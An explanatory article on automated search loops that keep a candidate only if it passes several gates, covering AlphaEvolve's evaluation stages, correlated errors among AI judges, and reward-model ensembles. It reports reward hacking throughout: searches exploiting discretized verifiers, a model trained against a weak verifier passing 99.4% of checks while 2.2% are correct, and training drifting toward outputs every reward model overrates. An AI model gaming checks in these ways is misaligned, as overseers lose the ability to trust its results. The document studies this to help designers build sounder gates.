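# Automated Search When Every Candidate Must Pass Several Gates

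## The search loop and the all-gates rule

Automated search uses software to improve something, such as a computer program, a mathematical construction, a chip layout, or the written instructions for an AI agent. The software repeatedly proposes a change, tests the result, and keeps or discards it according to a fixed rule. Researchers in evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that borrows from natural selection, have built such loops since the 1960s. Language models have made these loops useful for more problems, because a model can propose a sensible edit to hundreds of lines of code, where older methods changed a number or swapped two symbols.

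Designers of these loops usually care about several properties, such as whether a program is correct, fast and safe. The simplest way to protect them all is to test each one separately and keep a new version only if it passes every test. Animal breeders use the same rule when they cull animals that fall short on any one of several traits. The rule's effects over thousands of rounds of search are harder to work out than the rule itself.

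### One turn of the loop

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) describes the loop generally enough to cover most systems of this kind. One turn goes as follows.

1. The loop holds an incumbent, the version it currently keeps.
2. A proposer generates a candidate, usually by editing the incumbent. The proposer may be random mutation, a language model, or a whole optimization run of its own.
3. The loop evaluates the candidate: it runs the tests and records the scores.
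4. An acceptance rule turns the scores into a yes or a no.
5. After a yes, the candidate becomes the new incumbent. After a no, the old incumbent stays. Either way the next turn begins at step 2.

If *h*ₜ is the incumbent at turn *t* and *h*′ is the candidate, the rule sets *h*ₜ₊₁ to either *h*′ or *h*ₜ. Only this rule can change the incumbent.

Few proposals are worth keeping. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent running for two days to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped.

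Some searches keep many versions at once. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these with plain local search, which keeps only one. In its example, the goal is to draw as many edges as possible between 50 points without making a triangle or a four-sided cycle. Local search starts with a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if the score improves. It stops when no small change helps, so it can get stuck on a graph that isn't the best possible.

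AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code with language models, keeps a population of programs instead. On each turn, it draws a parent program and a few others as inspiration from a database, builds a prompt from them, has a language model write an edit, applies the edit, runs the evaluator, and adds the result to the database (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A candidate can be useful without beating the best program, because a mediocre program with an unusual idea may become the parent of a good one. GigaEvo, an open reimplementation, sorts programs into cells, and a new program replaces the one in its cell only if it scores better (Khrulkov, Galichin and colleagues, *GigaEvo*, 2025).

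The two pictures are more similar than they appear, because Hamm and Zhang count the pool of earlier candidates as part of the proposer. However much searching happens inside the pool, it produces one candidate, and someone or something has to decide whether to put that candidate into use.

### Gates

A gate is one pass-or-fail condition on a candidate. Most gates compare a score with a threshold. A candidate passes gate *i* if its score on test *i*, *s*ᵢ, is at least the threshold *t*ᵢ. When lower numbers are better, as with running time, we flip the sign of both. When a test returns only yes or no, we count yes as 1 and no as 0, and set the threshold at 1.

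The all-gates rule accepts a candidate only if it passes every gate. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, a design proposal without experiments, gives a typical example for an agent that edits itself. The new version must beat the old one on held-out tasks by a set amount, reach a set level of safety, and raise risk by no more than a set amount. Any new permissions must already have approval. The new version must also have a complete history and a way to roll the change back. Yang puts the thresholds outside the agent's control. *TAME* uses a similar rule. The average score must rise by a set amount, and the score in every task category must stay above a floor, so ten categories would give eleven gates.

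There is a second way to write the rule. Subtract each threshold from its score and call the difference the surplus. Then "every score is at least its threshold" is the same statement as

min(*s*₁ − *t*₁, *s*₂ − *t*₂, …, *s*ₖ − *t*ₖ) ≥ 0.

The smallest surplus is one of the surpluses, so if all of them are zero or more, the smallest is too. Conversely, every surplus is at least as large as the smallest, so if the smallest is zero or more, they all are.

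The second form shows that the verdict depends only on the lowest surplus. A candidate that clears nine thresholds easily but narrowly misses the tenth fails. Suppose one test starts reporting on a scale twice as large, with its threshold doubled to match. No surplus changes sign, so the verdict stays the same, but a different gate may now have the lowest surplus. Anyone who calls one score a candidate's "weakest" therefore has to settle the units first.

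### Three candidates, five rules

Four alternatives to the all-gates rule are a weighted average, a single score with penalties, Pareto comparison, and no gate. To see how they differ, suppose a search loop is improving the instructions for a customer-service agent. It scores each candidate out of 100 for accuracy, speed and safety, with a threshold of 60 on each.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Speed | Safety | Lowest surplus |
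|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 70 | 68 | +8 |
| B | 95 | 95 | 50 | −10 |
| C | 65 | 68 | 62 | +2 |

| Rule | Working | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| All gates: keep whatever scores 60 or more on everything | B fails on safety | A, C |
| Weighted average, equal weights: keep the highest | A 70, B 80, C 65 | B |
| Average minus 2 for each point below a threshold: keep the highest | A 70, B 60, C 65 | A |
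| Pareto: keep whatever no rival beats on every score | A beats C throughout; nobody beats A or B throughout | A, B |
| No gate | Accepts each proposal as it comes | A, B, C |

Each rule gives a different answer. The weighted average picks B because its high accuracy and speed outweigh its poor safety, even though B is the only candidate the all-gates rule rejects. Letting strengths offset weaknesses is sometimes right, since few people mind a slightly slower program that is much more accurate. But the weights allow this tradeoff for every quality, including those the designer would not knowingly sacrifice. The weights also depend on units in a way that gates do not. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* warns that an unbounded score added to one that runs from 0 to 1 will dominate the total, and advises dividing each score by its starting value first.

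With penalties, the result depends on the size of the penalty. B's average is 10 points higher than A's, but B falls 10 points short on safety. B therefore wins if the penalty is less than 1 point per point of shortfall, ties with A at exactly 1, and loses above that. A large enough penalty works as a gate, since no gain elsewhere can offset it.

Pareto comparison keeps B for another reason. It sets no minimum scores, so a candidate with a terrible score can stay in as long as no other single candidate beats it on every score. This becomes easier as more scores are added. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends using three to five scores, because with more than that, almost every program is the best on something and the search loses direction. The all-gates rule has the opposite problem, because each added gate can only shrink the set of candidates that pass.

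Loops with no gate are fairly common. Hamm and Zhang include Self-Refine, OPRO and ACE in this class. In these three methods, a language model rewrites its own answers, prompts or notes, and every rewrite goes into use, so the user gets whichever version comes last. Most of the loops they survey do have a rule, usually to keep a revision if it raises the mean score on a validation set, so a designer who wants an all-gates rule has to choose it deliberately.

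The all-gates rule separates candidates that pass from those that fail, but it does not rank the candidates within either group. In a loop with one incumbent and fixed thresholds, C could therefore arrive after A, pass every gate and replace it, even though C has lower scores than A on every gate. The usual fix is to add a gate that compares each candidate with the incumbent, such as "the average must rise". C is then accepted only if it arrives before A, so the order of arrival matters, and the new gate's threshold moves each time the incumbent changes.

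### AlphaEvolve's three stages

AlphaEvolve is a good example because Google now sells it as a cloud service and documents how it works. The customer supplies and runs the evaluator, the code that scores each candidate. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides that code into three stages, called "progressive testing gates".

The harness first validates each program by checking, without running its core logic, that the syntax is sound and the code breaks no security rules. A program that fails goes no further and receives a flat penalty, such as −1,000,000,000,000, and zeros for performance. Next, in verification, the harness runs the program in isolation and puts it through functional tests. Finally, evaluation measures whatever the customer wants to improve, such as speed or memory use. The harness then sends AlphaEvolve one overall score to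 maximize, the separate scores behind it, and text explaining any failures.

Only validation is a gate in the strict sense. In verification, the harness reports the share of tests passed, and the shortfall counts toward a penalty. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* explains that a program that passes 4 tests out of 5 is closer to correct than one that passes none, and that a pass-or-fail result would hide this difference from the search. Yet on its page about choosing a target, Google Cloud tells customers to keep correctness as a hard gate, so that a wrong program gets a failing score however fast it runs, and presents this as the main defence against gaming the metric. A customer cannot follow both pages exactly. The sensible compromise is probably to grade incorrect programs against one another while keeping all of them below every correct one. If the penalty is too small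 for that, correctness no longer works as a gate, because a fast wrong program can outrank a slow correct one.

Google's beginners' tutorial for the service has a cleaner example. The task is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. If any circles overlap or extend outside the square, the evaluator returns minus infinity and the program drops out of the ranking, however large its sum of radii. The language model can freely rewrite the packing algorithm but not the scoring code, which sits outside the block it can edit.

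### Running the gates in sequence

The stages run from least to most compute-intensive, which saves a great deal of computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating a single solution, but that compute would be wasted on a program with a missing bracket.

As a hypothetical but plausible example, suppose validation takes 1 second, verification 60 and evaluation 600, and that 40% of candidates pass validation and 10% pass both validation and verification. Running all three on every candidate takes 661 seconds each. Running them in sequence and stopping at the first failure takes an average of 1 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.1 × 600 = 85 seconds per candidate.

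With two gates, an exact rule determines which should go first. Suppose gate 1 uses *c*₁ units of resources per candidate and passes a share *p*₁ of candidates, while gate 2 uses *c*₂ and passes *p*₂. Running gate 1 first uses *c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ per candidate on average, and running gate 2 first uses *c*₂ + *p*₂*c*₁. Gate 1 should go first when *c*₁/(1 − *p*₁) is less than *c*₂/(1 − *p*₂), meaning it uses fewer resources per candidate it rejects. A check that uses few resources may therefore belong second if it rejects almost nothing.

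Reordering the gates or stopping at the first failure doesn't affect which candidates are accepted, provided that each gate's outcome for a given candidate is fixed. A candidate must pass every gate, whatever their order, so once it fails one, the remaining tests can't change the result.

Real cascades do not always meet the condition. AlphaEvolve can try new programs on a small scale before the main tests, and can hold back harder test cases until earlier results look promising. The small-scale trial is an extra gate, and it rejects programs that do badly on small cases but well on large ones, even though the full evaluation would have passed them. Measured running times also vary, so a program near a threshold may pass in one run and fail in another.

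Early stopping may also change which candidates the search produces later, even though it doesn't change the verdict on any given candidate. When a program fails validation, the language model receives an error message but no information about the program's speed, so it has less to go on when it writes the next one.

### What the rule leaves open

A false pass occurs when a candidate passes a gate without having the property the gate is meant to test. Several gates should catch more bad candidates than one, but how many more depends on whether the gates make the same mistakes. The number of bad candidates that get through also depends on how many candidates are tested. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* gives a limit of 100,000 programs per experiment. At that limit, if most programs are bad, a set of gates that wrongly passes one bad program in a thousand will admit nearly a hundred.

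A search can exploit loopholes in a gate. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve do this with their verifiers. Some of their problems required a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, but the verifier tested a discrete version of it. A function that is positive at every point on a grid but negative in between could pass such a test while violating the condition.

Many candidates may pass every gate, and the all-gates rule does not rank them, so it does not determine where the search settles. The search can also reject good candidates that deserved to pass, which are false rejections, and it can lose properties that no gate measures. For example, in *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) deleted safeguards one at a time from the instructions of AI agents that had several overlapping ones. While another working safeguard still blocked the harm, a deletion added almost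 no harm that a gate could observe.

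## Independence between gates

Suppose three gates each wrongly pass one bad candidate in ten. Multiplying the rates gives one bad candidate in a thousand getting past all three, which is correct only if the gates are independent. People use "independent" in at least three ways.

A designer who calls gates independent may mean that different people or companies built them, for instance that each gate uses a judge model from a different AI lab, or that they test different properties, such as accuracy, speed and safety. The statistical meaning is stricter, and it is the only one that justifies multiplying the gates' error rates. It requires that, among bad candidates, passing one gate makes a candidate no more and no less likely to pass another, and that the same holds among good candidates.

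Independence between gates matters among bad candidates, because the problem arises when gates pass the same ones. Across all candidates, two decent gates often agree simply because both respond to quality, and that agreement is harmless.

Building the gates separately doesn't prevent this, as the evidence below shows. Multiplication also fails when the gates test different properties. Suppose a good candidate needs accuracy, speed and safety, and every bad candidate lacks exactly one of them. Each gate passes 10% of the candidates that lack its property and 95% of those that have it. Only the safety gate tests for what an unsafe candidate lacks, so the candidate passes all three gates with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 9%. That is ninety times the one in a thousand that multiplication gave.

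### The odds calculation

To find how many accepted candidates are good, it is easiest to work with odds, the number of good candidates for each bad one. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the gates = odds before × (share of good candidates that pass every gate) / (share of bad candidates that pass every gate).

This holds for any set of gates. If the gates' errors are statistically independent, each share is a product over the gates, and the formula becomes

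odds after = odds before × (*g*₁/*b*₁) × (*g*₂/*b*₂) × … × (*g*ₖ/*b*ₖ),

where *g*ᵢ is the share of good candidates that pass gate *i* and *b*ᵢ is the share of bad candidates that pass it.

In a hypothetical search, 1% of candidates are good, and each gate passes 95% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. The odds that a candidate is good start at 1 to 99, and each gate it passes multiplies them by 9.5. If the search starts with 100,000 candidates, one gate leaves 950 good and 9,900 bad, so 8.8% of the accepted candidates are good. A second gate raises that share to 47.7%, and a third raises it to 89.6%, leaving about 857 good candidates and 99 bad ones.

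The formula also shows where to focus effort on a gate. Halving the share of bad candidates that pass doubles the odds that a passing candidate is good. Raising the share of good candidates that pass from 95% to 100% improves those odds by only about 5%, though it also stops the gate from rejecting good candidates.

### A flaw that every gate misses

Now suppose that 2% of the bad candidates have a flaw that no gate detects, so they always pass. The other bad candidates pass each gate independently at a rate of 8.2%, which keeps each gate's overall rate at 10%. A designer who measured the gates one at a time would see no difference from the first example.

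| Gates | Good candidates kept | Good share of accepted, independent errors | Good share of accepted, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 47.7% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 89.6% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 98.8% | 29.1% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 99.9% | 28.1% |
| 10 | 59.9% | over 99.9% | 23.2% |

With the shared flaw, the good share peaks at three gates and then falls. After three gates, almost all the remaining bad candidates are the 1,980 with the flaw. Further gates can't remove these, but each one rejects 5% of the remaining good candidates. Even if the gates never rejected a good candidate, the good share could not exceed 33.6%, because the 1,000 good candidates would remain with the 1,980 flawed ones.

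If the third gate still passed 10% of bad candidates but caught the flawed ones as often as other bad candidates, the good share after three gates would be 76.5% instead of 29.7%. This gate would have the same error rates as the original when tested alone.

The designer can see the difference by testing a gate on bad candidates that earlier gates have passed. In the shared-flaw example, the first gate passes 10% of bad candidates, the second passes 27% of the bad ones that reach it, and the third passes 77%. Multiplying these rates gives the share of bad candidates that pass all three gates.

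Overlap between gates can help when they wrongly reject good candidates. If three gates all reject the same 5% of good candidates, together they keep 95% of the good ones, compared with 85.7% if their errors were independent. The ideal set of gates would therefore wrongly reject the same good candidates but wrongly pass different bad ones.

### How many errors AI judges share

Researchers can measure shared errors by giving many language-model judges the same items with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, did this with ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. Each judge saw two responses and chose the better one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. With *n* judges and an average correlation of ρ, the average vote is about as precise as that of

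*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which here is 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never take the figure above 1/ρ, or about 5.

Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if they erred independently. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. The cause is unclear. Adjusting for how hard the weaker judges found each item barely changed the result on the main benchmark, and a common type of reinforcement learning did not reproduce it in smaller models.

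The errors of strong and weak judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but the weak, open-weight judges, with the same style of prompt, were right only about 66% of the time. If such a judge errs equally often on good and bad candidates, adding it as a gate multiplies the odds that a passing candidate is good by 0.66/0.34, or about 1.9, but also rejects about a third of the good candidates.

The figure of 3.5 judges describes an average vote, but an all-gates rule depends on how often every judge errs at once. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the truth. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same label, they were right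 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

Some of those errors may reflect ambiguity in items on which people also disagreed. Kohli allowed for this by letting each judge's error rate vary with how much people disagreed about an item. That explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in the panel's majority-vote accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer grouping of items.

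*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, for groups of three or more, pairwise correlations cannot show how often the whole group fails together. In the shared-flaw example, the correlation between two gates' false passes is 0.18, slightly below the average for the ten open-weight judges. Three gates with the same individual and pairwise rates could let through anywhere from 0% to 2.65% of bad candidates, so the good share of accepted candidates could be anywhere from 24.6% to 100%.

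Chen also found evidence of such a cluster of shared failures in real models. In a set of competition mathematics problems, 5.2% were missed by all 67 models in the study. A standard statistical model that Chen fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Only 17 problems make up the 5.2%, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 3% or as high as 8%. The models were solving problems rather than judging candidates, but the same arithmetic applies to gates.

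Comparing where judges disagree does not reveal errors they all share, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each judge's score can be written as the response's true quality, plus a constant for that judge and prompt, plus an error. If the true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. Nobody can therefore tell from the scores alone whether a response is excellent or whether every judge overrates it.

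Finding an error that all the judges share requires an outside measure of quality, such as an exact check of the answer. One additional judge model is not enough, because random noise in its scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the others. Two outside measures can separate the noise from the shared error, but only if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors.

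### Repeated selection

So far each candidate has faced the gates once. Suppose instead that the search keeps a population, retests every member each round, and copies the survivors until the population is back to its original size. If a flawed type always passes and a good type passes all three gates 85.7% of the time, the ratio of flawed to good grows by a factor of 1/0.857, or about 1.17, each round, and by a factor of about 22 over twenty rounds.

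In the shared-flaw example, there are about two flawed candidates for each good one at the start and 43 after twenty rounds. If the search started with only one flawed candidate per million good ones, the two types would be equally common after about 90 rounds. Adding gates makes the ratio of flawed to good candidates grow faster, because good candidates have more chances to fail. With ten gates, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.67 each round, or about 28,500 over twenty rounds.

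This compounding requires good candidates to face a new risk of rejection each round, for example from sampling noise in the tests. If a gate always rejects the same good variants, they disappear in the first round, and the remaining good variants do not decline relative to the flawed type. The compounding also requires retesting. A loop that keeps one incumbent and never retests it loses time when it wrongly rejects a good candidate, but the incumbent stays in place until another candidate passes.

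### Training against a fixed verifier

Bad candidates can become more common even when the gates never reject a good one. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study reinforcement learning in which an automatic verifier gives a language model's response a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes rewarded responses more likely. The verifier gives every correct response a reward of 1, but it gives the same reward to some incorrect ones, which Moya and colleagues call hacks.

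Let *q* be the share of hacks among accepted responses. Let **c**, **h** and **r** be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. Each gradient is a vector that gives the change in the model's parameters that most quickly makes that group more likely. The share of hacks grows exactly when

(**h** − **c**) · (**c** − **r**) + *q*|**h** − **c**|² > 0.

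The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also moves the model from correct responses toward hacks. This could happen if correct responses and hacks need the same format or final step, and the hack is simpler to learn. The term is negative when this learning instead moves the model away from hacks and toward correct responses.

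The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It arises because hacks supply part of the reward that drives training, and their contribution grows with their share. A model may therefore be safe while hacks are rare but start to drift once they pass a certain share. If the leakage is zero, even a small share of hacks will gain on correct responses, as long as **h** and **c** differ.

A toy case in the paper shows how this can happen even when the reward doesn't favor hacks. A model chooses among one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, with one adjustable parameter for each. Training favors whichever accepted response is already more common. The hack's share grows if the model starts with a 30% chance of the hack and a 20% chance of the correct response, and shrinks if those chances are swapped.

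Correct responses can become more common even as hacks make up a growing share of accepted responses, because total acceptance rises too. In a small simulated problem, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of hacks among accepted responses. At 10%, correctness improved throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the start.

In one experiment, a small language model was trained to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The setup invites this failure, so the figures don't show how common it is, only that a training record can look nearly perfect when the model has almost stopped doing the task.

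Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect this from the record alone, because the prompts, responses and rewards would be identical if every accepted response were correct. As with the panel of judges, detecting it requires outside information. In this experiment, when they checked a quarter of the accepted responses for true correctness and used the results to adjust training, correctness reached 95.2%.

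The model has one verifier and no false rejections. An all-gates rule can serve as that verifier because it also returns one yes or no, but real gates reject some good responses. The growth condition still holds if **c** refers only to the correct responses that the gates accept. Adding gates then helps only by removing hacks from the accepted set. In the shared-flaw example, a fourth gate would cut the share of bad candidates that pass from 2.05% to 2.00%, which would still leave many that training could exploit.

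### Ensembles of reward models

Shared errors have been tested longest in reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's responses. Developers train the language model to earn high scores, but past a certain point the score often keeps rising while the real quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. An obvious defense is to use several reward models, known as an ensemble.

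*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested worst-case optimization, which gives each response the lowest score from any reward model in the ensemble. This is close to an all-gates rule, where the lowest surplus alone decides whether a candidate passes. Worst-case optimization should prevent overoptimization as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the response, but this condition fails when all the models share a flaw that makes them overrate it.

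Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained five small reward models on its labels, varying only the random seed. They first sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest ensemble score. Worst-case optimization, which uses the lowest of the five scores, showed no overoptimization, even when they deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimization with the flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, worst-case optimization reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for straying from the original model.

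Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, then tried an ensemble of three small output layers on one shared network. Taking the lowest of the three scores worked about as well as using three separate reward models. They present this as a saving in memory and time, but it may also mean that the separate models were not very different.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarization task, responses chosen by an ensemble's average score beat the original model's 90% of the time with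 different pretraining seeds and 87.3% with only different fine-tuning. The figure for a typical single reward model was 85.3%. Taking the minimum score was generally slightly worse than the other ways of combining scores.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared failures. With training, the share of a chatbot's answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with only about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length on one task, while on another that rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble favored these changes, so using the mean or minimum of their scores could not have stopped them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes responses far from the data the reward models learned from, where all of them extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

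Later work supports part of this explanation. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found that a reward model picked the better of two responses 75.9% of the time when the responses resembled its training data, and 58.1% when they did not. Guessing would give 50%. The unfamiliar responses became more common as training went on. A gate's error rate on early candidates may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate later in the search.

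One remedy is to retrain the reward model on the language model's latest responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds and compared several designs, including worst-case optimization over the reward models from successive rounds. Retraining helped, especially when they kept all earlier preference data, but some overoptimization remained in every design.

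Using models from different developers did not solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve math problems with a reward averaged over four evaluators: the model itself and three others from different developers. Accuracy improved at first but declined with longer training, even as the average reward kept rising.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a larger ensemble removes independent errors, but training then converges on whatever the shared bias favors. Some new methods still assume independence. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest of several reward estimates and treats each as an independent estimate of the true reward.

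Afrin and Shihab add the effect of search. When a system keeps the highest-scoring of *K* candidates, the average score overstates the winner's quality, in expectation, by at most a constant plus √(2*v* log *K*), where *v* reflects the spread of the error in the average score. The bound assumes that extreme errors are rare. More judges reduce *v*, but only down to the level of the shared error. The bound rises slowly with more candidates, and going from 32 to 100,000 multiplies the square-root term by about 1.8.

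They also compared the minimum with the mean, using five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. The minimum picked a correct answer 10.8% of the time and the mean 10.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The model that wrote the answers was weak, with only about 3% of them correct, so a stronger model might show a difference between the two rules.

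## What "weakest gate" means and where selection pressure goes

Designers who stack several gates often worry that the search will concentrate on the weakest one. The worry rests on three premises:

1. The search moves toward the kinds of candidates that pass more often.
2. A unit of effort raises the chance of passing more at some gates than at others. Effort here means whatever the search has in limited supply, such as edits, training steps or room in a prompt.
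3. Effort raises that chance most at the weakest gate.

Premises 1 and 2 hold for almost any search that works. Premise 3 depends on what "weakest" means, and the word has at least three meanings. The weakest gate could be the least tight, meaning that it passes the most candidates. It could be the least valid, meaning that it has the highest rate of false passes. Or it could be the one that takes the least effort to satisfy. In a hypothetical search for better programs, these are three different gates.

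| Gate | Current candidates that pass | Candidates without the property that pass anyway | Edits needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program compiles | 95% | 1% | 5 |
| AI judge finds no security flaw | 60% | 20% | 8 |
| Program has under 200 lines | 10% | 0% | 1 |

The compile check is the least tight gate, the AI judge is the least valid, and the line limit takes the least effort to satisfy. The line limit is also the tightest of the three, so a gate can be weak in one sense and strict in another. The claim that search concentrates on the weakest gate is false if "weakest" means least tight. If it means least valid or least effort to satisfy, the claim is true only under certain conditions.

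### The tightest gate gets the most pressure

Let *p*ᵢ be the share of current candidates that pass gate *i*. If the gates pass candidates independently, the share that passes all of them is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ, so ln *P* = ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₖ.

The slope of ln *p* is 1/*p*, so a small rise of Δ in *p*ᵢ raises ln *P* by about Δ/*p*ᵢ, and *P* grows by about that proportion. The same rise therefore increases *P* more at a gate with a lower pass rate.

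If two independent gates have pass rates of 90% and 10%, 9% of candidates pass both. Raising the easy gate's pass rate to 95% lifts the joint rate to 9.5%. Raising the hard gate's to 15% lifts it to 13.5%, a gain nine times as large. If every candidate passed the easy gate, the joint rate would still be only 10%, but it would be 90% if every candidate passed the hard one.

This comparison assumes equal rises in the pass rates, but the same effort might produce unequal ones. Suppose that scores on each test follow a normal distribution, and that effort raises both sets of scores by the same small fraction of a standard deviation. The easy gate's threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations below the average score, and the hard gate's lies 1.28 above it. The curve has the same height at both points, so the shift carries the same share of candidates over each threshold, and the ratio is still nine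 to one. More effort would go to the easy gate only if its scores rose more than nine times as fast as the hard gate's.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formula to train models on many separate problems. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average pass rate over the problems, so an extra percentage point counts equally on an easy problem and a hard one. The paper's method aims to maximize the average logarithm of the pass rate instead, which divides each problem's gradient by its pass rate and so gives hard problems more weight. With gates, multiplying the pass rates produces this weighting automatically.

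The method sets a problem's gradient to zero if no attempt at it succeeds. A similar limit applies to gates. The formula gives infinite pressure for a gate that no candidate passes, but a search that sees only pass or fail has no successful candidate to build on, so it needs a graded score or a lucky pass.

### When the tightest gate changes

As a search improves on its tightest gate, another gate becomes the tightest. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through several rounds of training. They gave it competition math problems in several languages. A response counted as a success only if it had the right answer, its visible reasoning was in the requested language, and it ended normally, without looping or hitting the length limit. The averages for the five non-English languages were as follows.

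| Stage | Right answer | Right language | Normal ending | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2% | 39.8% | 95.3% | 28.6% |
| After fine-tuning on multilingual solutions | 61.4% | 99.4% | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 60.0% |

At release, language was the hardest gate to pass because the model mostly reasoned in English. Fine-tuning fixed the language problem and doubled the rate at which the model passed every gate, even though accuracy fell by 15 percentage points.

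By Li and colleagues' own figures, the bottleneck seems to have moved straight from language to correctness, although they describe it as moving to termination in between. After fine-tuning, about 98% of the correct answers already passed the language and termination gates, so nearly all the responses that failed to end were also wrong. Reinforcement learning then fixed the looping, but the share of responses passing all three gates stayed at 60%. The fix did save computation, raising successes per token in the other languages from 73% of the English level to 102%. Li and colleagues used 70 problems and trained each model only once, so small differences in their results mean little.

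When gates overlap like this, the useful measure of a gate's tightness is its pass rate among candidates that pass all the other gates, not its overall pass rate. The formula Δ/*p*ᵢ still holds if *p*ᵢ is the pass rate among those candidates.

### Adding an objective inside the gates

Most searches also maximize something, such as speed, among the candidates that pass. Let *x* stand for everything the search can change, *f*(*x*) for the objective, and *g*ᵢ(*x*) for the surplus on gate *i*, which is the gate's score minus its threshold. The task is to maximize *f*(*x*) while keeping every *g*ᵢ(*x*) at zero or more.

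The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, named after three mathematicians, describe the best candidate *x*\*. They attach a number λᵢ, called a multiplier, to each gate, and require that:

- *g*ᵢ(*x*\*) ≥ 0 for every gate, so the candidate passes them all;
- λᵢ ≥ 0 for every gate;
- λᵢ*g*ᵢ(*x*\*) = 0 for every gate, so a gate with room to spare has a multiplier of zero;
- ∇*f*(*x*\*) + λ₁∇*g*₁(*x*\*) + … + λₖ∇*g*ₖ(*x*\*) = 0.

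The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The last condition means that any small change that improves the objective also pushes the candidate below the threshold of some binding gate.

A gate's multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable objective would rise if the designer lowered that gate's threshold. Lowering the threshold of a slack gate gains nothing, so its multiplier is zero. A binding gate normally has a positive multiplier, except when the objective peaks exactly at the threshold.

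The conditions assume that the objective and the surpluses vary smoothly, and they rule out some awkwardly shaped boundaries. Programs change in jumps, so the conditions are only a guide for program search. They also apply to a single candidate, while tightness is measured across a population. For example, the line limit in the first table rejects 90% of current candidates but would be slack for a best program of 120 lines.

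*Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric version. An applicant has two measurable features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and wants to change them as little as possible to pass two tests, 4*x*₂ − 3*x*₁ ≥ 1 and *x*₁ ≥ 1. From (0, 0), the nearest point that passes both is (1, 1), at a distance of √2, or about 1.41, and both tests bind there. An applicant who starts at (0, 2) only has to move to (1, 2), where only *x*₁ ≥ 1 binds.

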